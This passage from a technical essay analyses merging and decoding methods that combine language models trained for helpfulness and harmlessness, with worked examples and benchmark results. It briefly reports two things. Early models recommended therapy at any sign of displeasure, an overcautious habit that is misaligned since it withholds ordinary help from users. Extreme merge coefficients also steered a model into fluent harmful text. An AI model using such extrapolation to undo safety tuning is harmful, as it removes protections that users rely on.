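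Linear mode connectivity can fail even when training and mixing are perfect and produce this exact optimum. In the earlier example, a refusal scores (0, 10) on helpfulness and harmlessness, a partial answer (4, 4) and a full answer (10, 0). At β = 1, the two single-reward policies average 5.00 on each objective. The geometric mean of the two policies scores only 4.84 on each, because it gives more partial answers.

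### When averaged parameters give the same result

If the models' log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, averaging the parameters also averages the log-probabilities. This reproduces the geometric mean of the probabilities. Shi and colleagues point out that the linearity condition holds exactly for next-token probabilities when the models differ only in a final linear layer.

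Deeper layers multiply parameters together, which breaks the linearity. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and gives the safe response with probability σ(ab). It does so 98% of the time when a = b = 2, and also when a = b = −2, because the signs cancel. The average of these two networks has a = b = 0 and gives the safe response only half the time. Shi and colleagues describe the same problem in the attention layers of a language model, where reversing the signs of two parameter matrices leaves the model's outputs unchanged but ruins the average of the two versions.

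Starting from a shared model makes such an extreme case unlikely. Rame and colleagues show that averaging parameters approximates averaging the networks' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the parameters. The method therefore works better after short, gentle fine-tuning, although doubling the training length did no visible harm in their tests on news summaries and image captions.

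Shi and colleagues also prove that averaging has no general guarantee under the usual KL penalty, by showing that for some network and set of rewards, no average is optimal. Their proof shows only that such a case exists, so it doesn't establish how often averaging fails in practice. The earlier rewriting of the KL-penalised objective implies that an averaged policy falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from the geometric mean.

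### Combining next-token probabilities

Shi and colleagues propose multi-objective decoding, which runs all the models side by side and chooses each token using the weighted geometric mean of their next-token probabilities, instead of averaging their parameters. This needs more memory and computation than a single averaged model. They tested it on versions of Llama-2 7B trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal coefficients on all three, the overall reward was 12.8% higher than with averaged parameters. When trading off harmlessness against humour, the method did worse than models trained jointly on both rewards.

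The token-by-token version is itself an approximation, because the exact rule applies to whole responses. Suppose that a helpful model and a harmless model each begin with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" half the time. After "Sorry", both always refuse. After "Sure", the helpful model gives dangerous instructions 99% of the time and safe advice 1% of the time, and the harmless model does the reverse. With equal coefficients, the two methods give:

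| Response | Token by token | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 25% | 8.3% |
| Safe advice | 25% | 8.3% |
| Refusal | 50% | 83.4% |

Both models give "Sure" a probability of one half as the first token, so the token-by-token method picks it half the time, even though the models' predictions for what follows are completely different. The whole-response rule accounts for this difference and favours the refusal.

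Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the difference with GPT-2. They combined the model's predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", scored 200 completions, and compared the scores with the probabilities GPT-2 gives after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-response product and 0.090 for the token-by-token product, which scored bland completions such as "a great guy" too high and "Carl Sagan" too low. This is a toy example with a small, old model, but the mechanism is general.

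Their remedy keeps many partial responses at once, weights each by how well it fits the combined distribution, and repeatedly replaces those that fit poorly with copies of those that fit better. The results approach the exact distribution as the number of partial responses grows.

Imperfect training adds another error. If each model's log-probability for every whole response is within L of its ideal value, Shi and colleagues bound the loss from the whole-response product by 2L exp(C), where C limits how far the models have moved from the reference. Rewriting the KL-penalised objective gives a bound of 2βL, which is smaller whenever β is below 1. If each token's log-probability is off by at most 0.01, the log-probability of a 100-token response can be off by up to 1, so at β = 0.05 the loss is at most 0.1 reward points.

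### Merged and jointly trained models compared

Newer methods try to make averaging more accurate by choosing better models to average. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, explain the idea with a network that has two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The best parameters are (1, 1) for r₁ and (3, −1) for r₂. Their plain average, (2, 0), has a mean reward of −3.5, while the best possible mean reward is −2.6, at (2, −0.6). No coefficient reaches that point because it isn't on the line between the two single-reward solutions. The best point on the line has a mean reward of −2.86 and puts a coefficient of 0.71 on the second solution, even though the rewards have equal weights.

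Xie and colleagues therefore train each model on a mixture that favours one reward without ignoring the other. In the example, averaging the solutions from 60:40 and 40:60 mixtures gives about (2, −0.58), which is almost at the optimum. They tested the method on Llama-2 7B with helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. Its hypervolume, where higher is better, was 1.24, compared with 1.06 for rewarded soups and 1.08 for multi-objective decoding.

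They also compared merging with joint training on long answers to questions, using the smaller T5-large. With two objectives at a time, their method came close to the jointly trained models in one case and did better in the other two. With three objectives, it beat joint training, which in turn beat plain rewarded soups. All of these results come from automatic scorers.

In *Merge and Guide*, a later paper from the same group, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that adjusting parameters is too indirect a way to control a model. They add a second merged model that scores possible next tokens and steers the first as it generates text. They still build the first model by merging, because steering a single fixed model covered only a narrow range of trade-offs, however strong the guidance.

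Merging has also done well on goals closer to ethics. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) reports that merging models trained separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness produced models that did nearly as well as, or better than, models trained on all the data together. The goals did conflict, since training for honesty and training for harmlessness weakened each other. But the successful merges used methods that discard or filter conflicting parameter changes, so they don't show that plain averaging works.

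*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) shows how much the merging method can matter. It trained Qwen3-4B with checkable rewards in mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using tools. These are the average scores over nine benchmarks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.0 |
| Plain average of five specialists | 53.7 |
| Ties-merging of five specialists | 61.0 |
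| Joint training on all five | 61.2 |
| One model distilled from the specialists | 61.6 |

A plain average of five specialist models keeps only a fifth of each one's changes, which probably explains much of the average's shortfall. Ties-merging drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts before combining the rest. Joint training needed 58.3% of the computing time of separate training followed by distillation, but it badly damaged the model's ability to judge its own reasoning, which scored 58.1, compared with 82.3 after merging. The five tasks interfered little with one another, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness can require opposite answers to the same prompt.

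Jiang and colleagues compared plain averaging with training on different reward weights. On their Reddit summaries, averaging did far worse, reaching a hypervolume of 0.75 against 3.76 for evenly spaced reward weights. It beat evenly spaced weights on Deep Sea Treasure, although its solutions lay inside the front, and the two were level on another small task. The Reddit result is surprising because Rame and colleagues had found averaging competitive on the same kind of task, with similar rewards and the same KL coefficient. The most obvious difference is that Jiang and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Rame and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that larger networks are easier to merge, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of model size.

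### Whether a coefficient can act as an ethical weight

A coefficient c puts weight 1 − c on helpfulness and c on harmlessness, so the ratio of harmlessness to helpfulness weight is c/(1 − c). The civility game's threshold ratio of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.41. For the exact geometric mean, this threshold matters in practice when β is small. At β = 0.01, equal weights (c = 0.5) produce the ethical response almost every time.

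At a larger β, coefficients that sum to 1 limit how safe the policy can be, just as normalised reward weights do. To match an arbitrary weight w, the combined policy has to be proportional to

π_H(y) × [π_S(y) / πref(y)]^w,

where π_H and π_S are the policies trained on helpfulness and harmlessness alone. The equivalent for parameters is θ_H + w(θ_S − θref), which adds w times the change that harmlessness training made. No choice of c between 0 and 1 gives this combination.

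The ethical-weight theorem doesn't apply to averaged parameters in either form. Its proof relies on comparing all policies and on each policy's total reward being linear in the weight. Averaging produces only the models on one line through parameter space, and harmlessness can fall and rise again along that line, as it did in the two-parameter network.

Linear mode connectivity would rule out such a fall below the average of the endpoints, but it wouldn't give a threshold. In the civility game at β = 1, the endpoints have ethical values of −8.99 and 2.20. The hypothesis would guarantee only −3.39 at equal coefficients, and it would guarantee a value within 0.1 of the better endpoint only if that endpoint's coefficient were above 0.99.

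The safest model available may therefore be the one trained on harmlessness alone. Its training did not reward helpfulness, so nothing would lead it to choose the more useful of two equally safe answers, as an ethical-optimal policy would. Such a model might resemble Bai and colleagues' early models, which recommended therapy at any sign of displeasure. Xie and colleagues' mixed training avoids this extreme but narrows the range of weight ratios. With their most lopsided mixture, 80:20, ordinary averaging covers ratios only up to 4, and giving harmlessness a higher priority requires a negative coefficient on the other model.

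Coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1 are risky, though Xie and colleagues move their merged models up to 50% further from the starting model. If log-probabilities were linear in the parameters, this would have the same effect as dividing β by up to 1.5. Larger steps can break the model. When Shi and colleagues deliberately tried to make a model harmful with coefficients of 5 and −4, the model with averaged parameters just repeated one word, while multi-objective decoding still produced fluent and increasingly harmful text.

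Without a theorem, a developer can still test the averaged models directly, and producing them by averaging takes little compute. The held-out test that Chittepu and colleagues use for average cost would work here if adjusted for the number of coefficients tried. With eleven coefficients, each test should allow only about a 0.9% chance of approving a model above the cost limit, to keep the overall chance at 10%. The result wouldn't extend to a higher, untested coefficient.
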